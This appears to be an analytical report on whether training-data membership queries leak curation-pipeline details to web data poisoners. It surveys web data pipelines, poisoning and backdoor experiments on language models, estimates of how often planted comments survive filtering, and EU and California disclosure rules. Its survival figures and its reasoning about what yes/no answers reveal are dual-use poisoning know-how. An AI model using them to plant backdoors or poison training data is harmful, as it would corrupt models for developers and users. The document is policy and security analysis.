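# Dataset Membership Queries as an Information Leak to Data Poisoners

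## Membership queries, data pipelines and poisoning

A large language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece, which it learns to do by training on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the public web. The companies behind the best-known models have been reluctant to disclose what that writing includes, notably for legal reasons. Olsen, Lison and colleagues note in *FindMyText* (2026) that transparency rules such as the European Union's AI Act may eventually force these companies to disclose more.

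A developer can disclose more about its training data by answering membership queries, which are questions about whether a given item is in that data. A novelist might ask about her novel, or a newspaper about its archive. The query interface is the channel through which people ask and the developer answers. It could be a web form that a clerk reads or an automated search tool that handles thousands of questions an hour.

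Someone who wants to plant text on the web so that a future model learns something harmful from it could use the same interface. With enough yes-or-no answers, they might learn which pages get into the training data. How much they could learn depends on how web pages are processed before a model trains on them.

### From web page to training data

A web page goes through a curation pipeline of crawling, text extraction, filtering and duplicate removal before it can reach the model. An example is a page of bicycle repair advice on a small hobby site, with a few readers' comments at the bottom.

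A crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, has to reach a page before that page can enter a web-crawled dataset. Many developers start with data from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies part of the web and publishes the copies. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report which found that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's data. Its snapshot for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages.

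The bicycle page may still be missing from Common Crawl, for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its advice. Its owner may have barred crawlers in robots.txt, a file of instructions that Common Crawl's crawler obeys. The crawler also favours addresses near the core of the web's network of links, and few hobby sites are there. In the mailing-list exchange *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel (2022) says that Common Crawl caps the number of addresses it keeps from each site, chooses new ones partly at random, and removes any it has not observed for 13 months. It also truncates very long pages. The cut-off has been 5 MiB since March 2025 and was 1 MiB before that, according to an erratum on a post by Lindahl, the organisation's chief technology officer.

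The next step is text extraction. The crawler stores each page as code, including menus, headers and footers, and extraction software tries to keep only the main text. The repair advice will probably survive this step, but the comments are less likely to. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced comments in copies of real pages with their own text and ran a common extraction tool on them. The tool kept 71.9% of the replacements. No automated advertisements came through, because Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that load them have run.

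Filters then remove most of what is left. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes these filters in unusual detail. A blocklist removes addresses known for spam or adult content. Simple rules discard documents that are too short, too long or repetitive, that contain too many symbols or too few letters, or that consist of stock spam phrases. A language classifier keeps only English documents. A bicycle page with three lines of advice could be discarded for being too short, and one with long tables of gear ratios for having too few letters.

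The Olmo 3 pipeline then removes duplicates in three rounds. The first removes exact copies. The second groups near-identical documents, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and keeps only the most recently crawled member of each group. The third cuts long passages that recur across the collection. A classifier then scores each remaining document for quality within one of 24 topics, and the developers sample unevenly from the result to build the training mix. In one illustrative setting, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. They also give science and software much more weight than those topics have on the web, so documents about cycling are less likely to be included.

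| Point in the *Olmo 3* web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the main training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one captured document in eighty reaches the main training mix. The survival rate for distinct texts is higher, because many of the discarded documents are copies of ones that were kept. If the cyclist had posted the same advice on two sites, one page could be removed and the full text would still be in the data.

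Other developers order the steps differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies before running any quality filter and exempts mathematical pages from the classifier-based filter. The *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline also removes exact copies early, reducing 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its address blocklist. Thresholds also vary. CuraWeb keeps a page if its language classifier is more than 50% confident that the text is English, while the filters that Graf and colleagues ran require 65%. A bicycle page full of French part names could therefore pass CuraWeb's language filter but fail the stricter one.

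### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting or altering items.

In a harmless example, Graf and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text plus a small amount of invented questions and answers that praised one brand over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When one training token in a thousand came from the invented text (a token is a word or part of one), the largest model favoured the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, averaged over three pairs of rivals, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training as a chat assistant removed most of this difference, leaving the rates at 54.0% and 51.3%.

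A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a model to switch from English to German only when it met a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, since a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it. Planting a backdoor does not necessarily take much text either. In the same work, 250 documents were enough to plant one that made models of several sizes produce gibberish.

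Those experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it through the pipeline, and the chance that an item planted on the web ends up in the final training data is its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues estimated it for text in public comment sections by multiplying the chance that a crawled page carries comments at all, the chance that a comment survives extraction, and the chance that the page then survives the filters:

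0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13%, though their introduction gives 0.15%. The figure comes from simulation, since the researchers posted nothing on live sites. It applies to the filters of one open pipeline.

The calculation shows why information might help a poisoner. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that an outside poisoner does not normally know whether or when a developer will collect a given page. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a large earlier literature had assumed an attacker who could alter the training set. They showed that two kinds of public knowledge can spare the attacker from guessing. Some datasets are lists of addresses whose contents each user downloads later, so anyone can see which addresses are included. Others are snapshots taken on a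 schedule, so anyone who knows the schedule knows when pages will be collected. A query interface is a possible third source.

### What a membership query asks

The answer to "Is my article in your training data?" depends on what counts as the article, which collection the developer searches, and how much information it returns.

The narrowest query searches for an exact string of text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes Infini-gram, a public tool that searches the published training sets of some open models and counts exact matches in about thirty milliseconds. Infini-gram misses a copy if a quotation mark is curly instead of straight or a line break is in a different position. The count is therefore a minimum, and a count of zero does not prove that the text is absent.

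For that reason, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also counts near-duplicates as members, so a passage belongs to the training data if some training passage lies within a set distance of it. Near-duplicates are harder to find because extraction and clean-up may have altered the stored copy. Olsen and colleagues convert short runs of words into numerical fingerprints, keep a selection of them, and look for chains of matching fingerprints in the same order and with roughly the same spacing. They tested the method on 1,000 edited passages that still shared about half a page with a stored document and 1,000 rewritten passages that shared at most a sentence or two. Over a collection of 171 million web pages, it scored 0.999 at separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A standard near-duplicate method scored 0.691. By design, the method counts full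 paraphrases and translations as absent.

For a query about a whole work, the developer must also decide how much of the work has to be in the dataset for the answer to be yes. A novel may be present as a complete copy, a pirated chapter or forty quotations in reviews. A query about a web domain does not involve matching text. Common Crawl's public index already lets anyone enter a domain, choose a crawl and see which of the domain's pages the crawler captured.

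That index covers the raw crawl, not the much smaller final training set. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops most captured documents, so the bicycle page can be in the crawl but absent from training. "Final" is also ambiguous, because developers often finish with a shorter stage of training on a separate mix. The Infini-gram index for the Olmo 2 models leaves that mix out. A query about the main training set can therefore correctly return "no" even when the document is in the later mix.

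A membership query may return a yes or no, a count, a date or a list. Each of these gives both honest users and attackers more information than the one before. Dates are easy to misread. If a pipeline keeps only the newest of several near-copies, as Olmo 3's does, the recorded date is when the crawler fetched that copy, and the text may have been online for years before that.

A developer answers these queries from its own records, but outsiders can also test a model's behaviour to infer whether one particular item (membership inference) or a whole collection (dataset inference) was in its training data. Inference depends on what the model has retained, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* stresses that failure to extract a text from a model is no evidence that the text was absent from training. The developer's answer instead depends on how well it searched its records and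 how honestly it reports the result. Zingg and colleagues note that outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm that a model was trained on the data its developer names, even when the developer publishes everything.

### The leak argument

The case against answering membership queries, or at least against answering them freely, rests on four premises:

1. Answers reveal how the curation pipeline works: what it collects, what it filters out and when.
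2. Attackers cannot get that information otherwise.
3. The information makes poisoning cheaper or surer.
4. Safeguards cannot remove the leak without making the answers useless to honest askers.

The argument needs all four to hold. Even then, it shows only that answering membership queries harms security, and someone would still have to weigh that harm against the benefit to authors, publishers and the public.

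Answers would reveal little about the pipeline if a "no" could have too many causes. The bicycle page might be missing because of robots.txt, randomness in crawling, its length, a near-copy elsewhere or a low quality score, and a "no" alone does not show which. An attacker could try to find the cause by asking about many pages that differ in one respect at a time. The answers would then still reveal little only if chance and duplicate removal hid the pattern, or if the developer answered only about the raw crawl, which would expose how it collects pages but none of its later filters.

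The claim that attackers have no other route is about the marginal leak, which is what they learn from a query interface that they couldn't learn without it. There is no marginal leak if the developer has already published its filters, or if crawl indexes and tests on the model give the same information. The claim may well hold for some companies and not others, since developers of open-data models already share their exact sources and curation tools, as Graf and colleagues point out. Security engineers have long distrusted "security by obscurity", protection that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. That distrust is harder to apply to training data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that computer security usually has a clear line between a system's design and the private data inside it, whereas demands for transparency in AI often concern the data themselves.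 An answer to a membership query discloses a little about both the design and the data.

Information about a data pipeline can help a poisoner by raising the probability that a planted item enters the training data. Someone who wants *n* planted items included, each with probability *p*, needs about *n*/*p* attempts, so doubling *p* halves the work. The information doesn't help much if it hardly changes *p*, or if the attack already takes so little work that halving it wouldn't change an attacker's plans. It also doesn't help if the pipeline changes too much between models, because answers to membership queries describe data that a developer has already collected, while the attacker is targeting the next collection. Zingg and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who knew a filter could evade it. Graf and colleagues write that how far attackers can exploit pipeline information "remains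 to be analyzed".

The last premise is false if even one safeguard works. The developer might restrict who can ask or how often, give coarser answers, add random error, or use cryptography to limit what each side learns. A safeguard works if it still gives rights owners (people or bodies with copyright in works that may have been used in training) dependable answers, but gives attackers too little information to map the filters. However, attackers can look like rights owners, because an attacker who writes a test page owns the copyright in it.

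## What developers must disclose about training data, and what they do disclose

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but neither requires them to answer membership queries. A California bill that would have required developers to provide a query interface passed the state Assembly but stalled in the Senate in August 2026. Poisoners can read the summaries too, so the marginal leak from membership queries includes only information that the summaries don't already reveal.

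### The European summary

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source (Article 53(1)(d)). This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check that a developer has filled in the summary correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used any particular work.

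Developers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). For pages that a developer crawled itself, it must name the crawlers, describe their purpose and behaviour (such as whether they obey robots.txt and stop at paywalls), give the first and last months of collection, and describe the kinds of site crawled. Large developers must also list the 10% of scraped domains that supplied the most content. Small and medium-sized ones must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

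A large developer that took pages from ten million domains would therefore have to name a million of them. The small bicycle site would probably not make the list. Since the form records only domain names such as example.com, a platform that hosts thousands of blogs under its own name could appear as one entry, which would reveal nothing about any single blog. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the Commission had not made clear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and other content, or how they should measure size. If developers ranked everything together by file size, a few video sites could push many sites that supplied only text off the list.

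The domain list has a larger gap, because it covers only a developer's own crawling. Ready-made public datasets such as Common Crawl's snapshots belong in another part of the form, where the developer gives the name of each large dataset, a link and, if it used only part of the dataset, its "general approach" to choosing that part. A developer could therefore take most of its web text from Common Crawl without having to name any of the domains it came from.

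The form requires very little about filtering. Developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but the Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer with a pipeline like Olmo 3's would therefore not have to disclose its quality classifier, its removal of duplicates or the weight it gives to each topic. Nor would it have to give the exact size of its dataset, since the form offers only three bands for text (under a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion). On his blog, Maynard compared 11 entries and found six in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a much smaller open model with three billion parameters.

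If a developer trains a released model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would significantly change the summary's contents. Outsiders could use successive updates to roughly estimate a series of collection dates, but these would help an attacker only if they made the next collection easier to predict.

The Commission also recommends something close to a membership query. For domains that are not on the published list, it encourages developers to tell rights owners and others with a legitimate interest, "upon request", whether they scraped and trained on protected works from a particular domain. The owner of the bicycle site could ask a developer, but the developer would not have to reply. The Commission sets no deadline for replies, no standard of proof that the asker owns the site and no limit on the number of requests, so a developer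 that wanted to answer would have to design those safeguards itself. The answer would cover a whole domain, so it would usually be much less specific than an answer about one page, though the two are the same if the domain has only one page.

Some wanted the Commission to require more. A report from an advisory council to the French culture ministry, CSPLA (2024), argued that the Act's wording did not rule out a list of the protected works used in training. The Commission decided that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary". It relied on the Act's preamble, which calls for a document that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and refers to "the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The Commission says it designed the form to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their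 models".

That description fits the curation pipeline, so the form protects much of what a poisoner would want to know. It does so for commercial reasons, and the notice does not mention poisoning.

### What developers have published

Most leading developers ignored the duty at first. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a training data summary as of March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. That month, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four developers, all with small or open-source models, had published one.

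The number of public summaries rose once the AI Office could issue fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the researchers believed should have one. In August they had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

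The August assessment harshly criticized the contents. It found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires a list. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshots, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Anyone who knew which snapshots a developer had used could look up a site's pages in Common Crawl's index. Without that information, the owner of the bicycle site would have to check every snapshot and still wouldn't know which ones the developer had used.

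OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) shows that little had changed at the company after the criticism.

| Part of the form | What the Commission requires | What OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers | Name, purpose and behaviour | GPTBot, with a description of how it treats robots.txt, paywalls and passwords |
| Period of crawling | First and last month | "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026" |
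| Crawled domains | Top 10% by size | Types of site, such as research repositories and government resources |
| Large public datasets | Name and link | "Common Crawl", with no snapshot named |
| Removal of illegal content | General description | Methods that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers |

The crawling period covers more than 13 years and starts before OpenAI existed, so somebody else presumably collected some of the pages. A poisoner would learn almost nothing from these dates about when GPTBot visits a given site. OpenAI also gives 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release, as the latest date for some of the data. That is more informative, but OpenAI does not say in the summary whether the late data came from the web, business partners or contractors.

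OpenAI does disclose one filter, which uses the United States Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal for deciding which domains to exclude. A poisoner could have guessed without this disclosure that a well-known pirate site was a poor place to plant text.

Site owners can learn more about crawling from their own servers than from these summaries. In the Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic says website operators can easily identify its crawler when it visits their pages. An attacker who runs a website can therefore tell that the crawler fetched a page, but not whether the page passed the filters.

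The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's received a C+ and a C. A summary from Pleias, a small French developer of open models, received an A+ for both. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with a D and an F.

A summary can score much higher for transparency than for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave the crawled-data section of OpenAI's summary 73% for transparency and 24% for usefulness. OpenAI had filled in the section's fields, but the evaluators found, among other faults, that it had "not properly provided" the main domains. An author could learn from the summary that OpenAI crawls the web with GPTBot, but not whether it had crawled her publisher's site.

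The AI Accountability Lab's December list does not revisit the lab's finding about domain names, so another developer may have started naming them since August. A developer that trained only on ready-made public datasets has no crawled domains to list, which might partly explain why several small open developers scored so well.

The Commission has begun to press for more disclosure. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with European copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

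It is unclear why developers withhold the domain lists. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's box for additional comments under the crawling questions. Before enforcement began, the European think tank Open Future suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that companies were buying time and waiting for someone else to publish the first compliant summary. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the Commission's notice gives security as a reason. Researchers such as Zingg and colleagues have discussed the connection between openness and poisoning, and a developer could adopt their argument, but the gaps in the current summaries are poor evidence that developers are already acting on it.

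Critics of the summaries want them to reveal more about curation. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. If regulators required summaries to disclose these, a poisoner might learn more about filtering from the summaries than from many membership queries, and a query interface would then leak less additional information.

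### California's summary law and the AB 412 design

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers to post high-level documentation about their training data, including where the datasets came from, when the data was collected, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. An illustrator may learn the name of a dataset and a period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI, the developer of Grok, is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused to temporarily block enforcement. xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that refusal, and the court had published no decision by 28 November.

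The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 23 June, describes a lawsuit as the only way for copyright holders to find out whether a developer trained on their work. AB 412, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have given them a cheaper way. Its final version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025) as amended on 30 June 2026, sets out a detailed design for a compulsory query interface.

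To ask about her book under the bill, a novelist would have submitted proof of her identity, a signature (her own or an authorised agent's) and the book's US Copyright Office number through a page on the developer's website. The bill covered works registered, preregistered or indexed with that office, along with certain sound recordings from before 15 February 1972, but not works in the public domain.

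The registration requirement addresses one of the objections in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. A coalition of opponents warned that thousands of people could claim to own a copyrighted work as soon as they commented on a webpage. They would own the copyright in their comments, but the bill gave them no right to an answer unless they had registered it. A poisoner would likewise have had to register the copyright in a test page to be entitled to an answer about it.

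A copyright number identifies a work but does not contain its text, so the developer would still need something to search for. The bill let developers request any further information that was reasonably necessary, but they could not insist on a copy "in a form suitable for training", since an author might reasonably not want to hand over her book to find out whether it had been used for training. This limit is hard to apply to text, because almost any readable copy is suitable for training. The bill mentioned "approximate content fingerprints" as one way to do the matching, and an author could perhaps send those instead if her software and the developer's computed them in the same way.

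The search had to find exact and "substantially similar" copies, including those changed in file format, resolution, cropping or excerpting, as long as the work's meaning was intact. This would have caught altered copies that exact-match tools miss. Slightly different versions of one page would also tend to get the same answer, even if the pipeline had kept one and discarded another, which would make it harder for someone to test a filter by changing one detail at a time.

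The developer had to search all training datasets "and other records" that were reasonably likely to hold relevant information. These could have included raw crawls and download folders, whose contents aren't always used to train a model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's account of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, but it did not train on every digital copy it held and kept some only for possible future use.

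It is not obvious whether Anthropic would have had to list one of those unused books if it turned up in a search under AB 412. The bill required developers to assess whether they had "used" a work "to develop" the model, and then to list the works "identified" by the assessment. Read narrowly, this covers only works in the training data, but a broad reading might include any stored copy. The difference matters for the leak argument because the answers would reveal much about the filters only if they were limited to the training data.

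The bill would have required the developer to send the asker a list of the works it found, but not to say which dataset they were in, where or when it had obtained them, how many copies there were, or why it had not found the others. In effect, the asker would have received a yes or no for each work, which is much less information than a public search tool for an open dataset can provide.

The developer had 30 days to answer, and each day after that without an answer counted as a separate violation. A rights owner could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, so a developer that was 100 days late with one answer could have owed $100,000. Before suing, the owner had to give the developer notice and 30 days to correct the violation.

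Owners could make one request per quarter to each developer about each model, or more if they had important new information. The bill set no maximum on the number of works in a request, so a publisher could have asked about its whole catalogue at once. The quarterly limit therefore restricted how often owners could ask more than how much they could ask. Someone using each set of answers to choose the next questions would have had four rounds a year under a single identity.

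The bill required developers to keep every request for as long as the model was in commercial use in California, plus five years. That would have created a record of who had asked about what, which an investigator could consult after discovering a poisoned model. The bill also restricted what developers could do with rights owners' information, so a developer that wanted to screen requests for suspicious patterns might have had to disclose that purpose in advance.

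The bill exempted models trained exclusively on datasets that anyone could get for free from the developer or a third party. It also exempted models trained without covered works, models trained only on works that the developer owned or had licensed for training, non-commercial academic and government research models, and models used exclusively to operate aircraft.

The exemption for public datasets is important because it means AB 412 would have required answers mainly from developers with closed data, whose answers could reveal the most new information to poisoners. Read literally, the exemption might also cover a model trained only on Common Crawl with secret filters, since the source dataset is public, even though nobody outside the company could tell which pages the filters had kept.

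The last amendments kept this basic design. The identity check, the use of copyright numbers, the 30-day deadline, the quarterly limit and the exemptions all appear in both the final text and the 11 June version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. The main addition on 30 June was a chance for the developer to fix a violation before a lawsuit, which Bauer-Kahan had agreed to at the committee stage. The final text also requires a good-faith search that is "reasonably calculated to produce accurate and complete results", which the committee's list of requirements does not mention.

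The bill required developers to document the requests they received and to search whatever data and records they still had. It did not require them to reconstruct the contents of datasets they had already deleted. One sentence in the analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to document the covered works they used, but neither the 30 June text nor the committee's own detailed list includes that requirement.

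The bill had passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16, and performers' and artists' groups supported it. Opponents included technology trade associations, Creative Commons and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Their coalition argued that the requirements were unworkable, would burden small companies and would "create significant risks to proprietary and sensitive information". The coalition did not mention poisoning in its published argument, which concerns compliance costs, litigation and confidential information, although the quoted phrase could be stretched to cover details useful to a poisoner.

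The California Senate's Appropriations Committee held AB 412 on 13 August 2026, which stopped it from reaching a floor vote. The Legislature's record showed no further action as of late September, after the 31 August deadline for passing ordinary bills in the two-year session. The bill has therefore failed, and supporters would have to introduce a new one to revive the idea.

Senator Peter Welch introduced a federal bill, the TRAIN Act (Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks), in 2024 and again in 2025. It would instead let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work obtain a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it had used, or records that identified them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it showed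 otherwise.

A subpoena is slower than a web form and requires a sworn statement from the asker, but it could reveal more than a yes-or-no answer. A copy of a work from the training set might show which parts text extraction had removed and how the developer had cleaned up the rest.

### Lookup tools for open datasets

People can already run membership queries on some datasets through public websites, without proving ownership. The contents of these datasets are open, or at least openly listed.

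| Tool | What the user enters | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | A string of text | The number of exact matches, and documents that contain them |
| OLMoTrace | A question to an Olmo model | Passages of the reply that also occur word for word in the training data, with their source documents |
| Have I Been Trained | A description or an image | Similar images listed in the dataset |
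| Data Portraits | A passage of text | The parts of the passage that match stored fingerprints |

Infini-gram comes closest to an ordinary membership query for text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's output. A user can check whether a sentence in a reply appears in the training data, though a match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that document.

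In 2022, the company Spawning launched Have I Been Trained, a tool that let artists search for their work in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses and captions that developers had used to train image generators. Artists could upload a picture and the tool returned images that resembled it, so they still had to judge whether any of them was a copy. Because the list was public, a poisoner could find out which sites were in it without the tool.

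Data Portraits is the most relevant to closed datasets. Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme built it in 2023 and demonstrated it on the Pile, a large open collection of text. They cut the collection into short runs of characters and stored a fingerprint of each in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether an item has probably been stored. The filter was about 3% of the size of the original data. A check sometimes gives a false match, but it does not miss a stored run. The documents cannot be read directly from the table, so a developer could publish one without publishing its training data. Anyone with a copy could then test as many passages as they liked, and the developer would have no record of the queries.

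These tools weaken the claim that complying with AB 412 was technically impossible, at least for text. Infini-gram already searches very large collections, and the fingerprint method of Olsen and colleagues still works on edited passages. But the tools don't show that a developer could easily have met the bill's full standard, which also applied to images, audio and video and to whatever other records the developer had kept.

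Search tools for open datasets are weaker evidence about security. An attacker who wants to study the Pile can download it, so leaving a Pile search tool unrestricted adds almost no risk for its operators. The same tool on a closed dataset would give outsiders information they could not get by inspecting the data themselves.

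## What a yes or no reveals about filtering

If a developer confirms that the bicycle page is in its final training set, the owner learns that the page got through every step of the curation pipeline. A poisoner could treat the page as a sample of what the developer accepts, though almost any encyclopaedia article would serve the same purpose without a query. To map a filter, the poisoner would also need to know what it rejects, and they can't tell from a "no" whether the filter rejected the page or it was absent for another reason.

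### How little a single "no" reveals

In *Olmo 3*, only about one captured document in eighty reached the main training mix, so an asker should expect a "no". In information theory, an answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For a captured document chosen at random, a "yes" would carry log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits and a "no" about 0.02 bits. The average answer would carry about a tenth of a bit.

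Much of that tenth of a bit reflects the removal of exact copies rather than filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a dataset that shrank from 245 billion pages to 97 billion when exact copies were removed, before any filter was applied to the text. *CuraWeb* lost 78% of its documents at the same step. If the cyclist asked about a removed copy by its web address, the answer would be "no" even though the developer had trained on identical text from another site.

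A developer that matches text instead of addresses avoids this problem, because any surviving copy produces a "yes". But the "yes" is then less certain evidence that the filters accepted the cyclist's own site, since they might have rejected it and accepted a magazine's reprint of the repair advice.

Filters also reject pages for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including tools that serve text or code with deliberate errors. They ran samples through copies of the public pipelines behind well-known training datasets. Genuine technical documentation survived the C4 pipeline 55.3% of the time and the FineWeb pipeline 0.3% of the time. None of the pipelines separated text with deliberate errors from clean text of the same kind. A "no" about a poisoned test page would therefore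 be poor evidence that the developer had noticed anything wrong with it.

### Where planted comments get lost

Graf and colleagues' work on comment sections shows how much different causes contribute to a "no" in one pipeline. They estimated an inclusion probability of about 0.13% using a method they call HalfLife. They took 181,857 pages from what was then Common Crawl's newest snapshot, searched the code for signs of comment software, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words as comments in copies of those pages, and 71.9% of the pairs survived text extraction.

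They then applied the public filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left after that:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

A duplicate filter made no difference.

The overall figure of 0.13% counts every page without comments as a failure. Someone who has posted a comment already knows that the page accepts them, so it is more useful here to start with 1,000 comments that are already on crawled pages. The published rates imply roughly the following (the numbers do not quite add up to 1,000 because of rounding):

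| What happens to the comment | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Text extraction drops it | 281 |
| Its page fails the rule-based filters | 512 |
| Its page fails the English-language filters | 123 |
| Its page fails the quality classifier | 44 |
| It reaches the final set | 39 |

The quality classifier causes fewer than one in twenty of the failures, so a poisoner who blamed it for a "no" would nearly always be wrong. It is probably the filter that a closed developer has tuned most and would most like to keep private. The split depends partly on the order of the filters, since a page that fails two filters counts only against the earlier one. According to *Olmo 3*, its rule-based and language filters would keep the same pages in any order.

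The planted text had little effect on these results. Pages with their original comments got through curation 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the altered copies, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it, so a poisoner who gets a "no" about the comment learns mostly about that page, which belongs to someone else.

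Advertisements did much worse than comments, although they also let outsiders put text on pages they do not own. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the advertising scripts. Most of the slots filled, but about three quarters held their contents in a separate frame, outside the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, which was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

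Graf and colleagues learned enough from a public crawl, a public extraction tool and public filters to rule out a method of planting text. They did not need a developer to answer any questions, so attackers can also get this information without a query interface for Olmo 3 and models with similar pipelines.

Closed developers are a harder case because their filters may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl captures through their copies of three public text pipelines. C4 kept 15.3%, FineWeb kept 8.7%, and DCLM-baseline kept 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the captures were in English, which explains many of the losses. A poisoner who assumed that a closed developer's filters resembled C4's, when they actually resembled DCLM-baseline's, would overestimate an ordinary page's survival rate by a factor of more than 70. Membership queries could correct that mistake. Even if the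 answers never revealed the filters in detail, they might show which public pipeline the filters most resembled, which is easier to find out.

### Comparing the crawl with the final set

A "no" is much easier to interpret alongside a second answer about whether the page was in the raw crawl. If the developer crawled the bicycle page but does not have it in the final set, something in the pipeline removed it. This rules out robots.txt and the randomness of crawling as causes, but not extraction or duplicate removal.

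Suppose a poisoner suspects that a developer's filters discard every page from hobby sites, rather than half of them, and that only one such page in ten reaches the filters. The chance of a "no" about a given page is 100% if the filters discard every page and 95% if they discard half. A "no" therefore multiplies the odds that they discard every page by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the poisoner knows that the page reached the filters, the chance of a "no" when they discard half falls to 50%, so a "no" doubles the odds. Without that knowledge, the poisoner would need about 14 "no" answers to double them.

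A poisoner who runs a website can often check Common Crawl's index or the server's own records to see whether a page was crawled. With an answer about the final set, they could then tell whether the page was filtered out. Answers about the raw crawl would mainly help with other people's pages.

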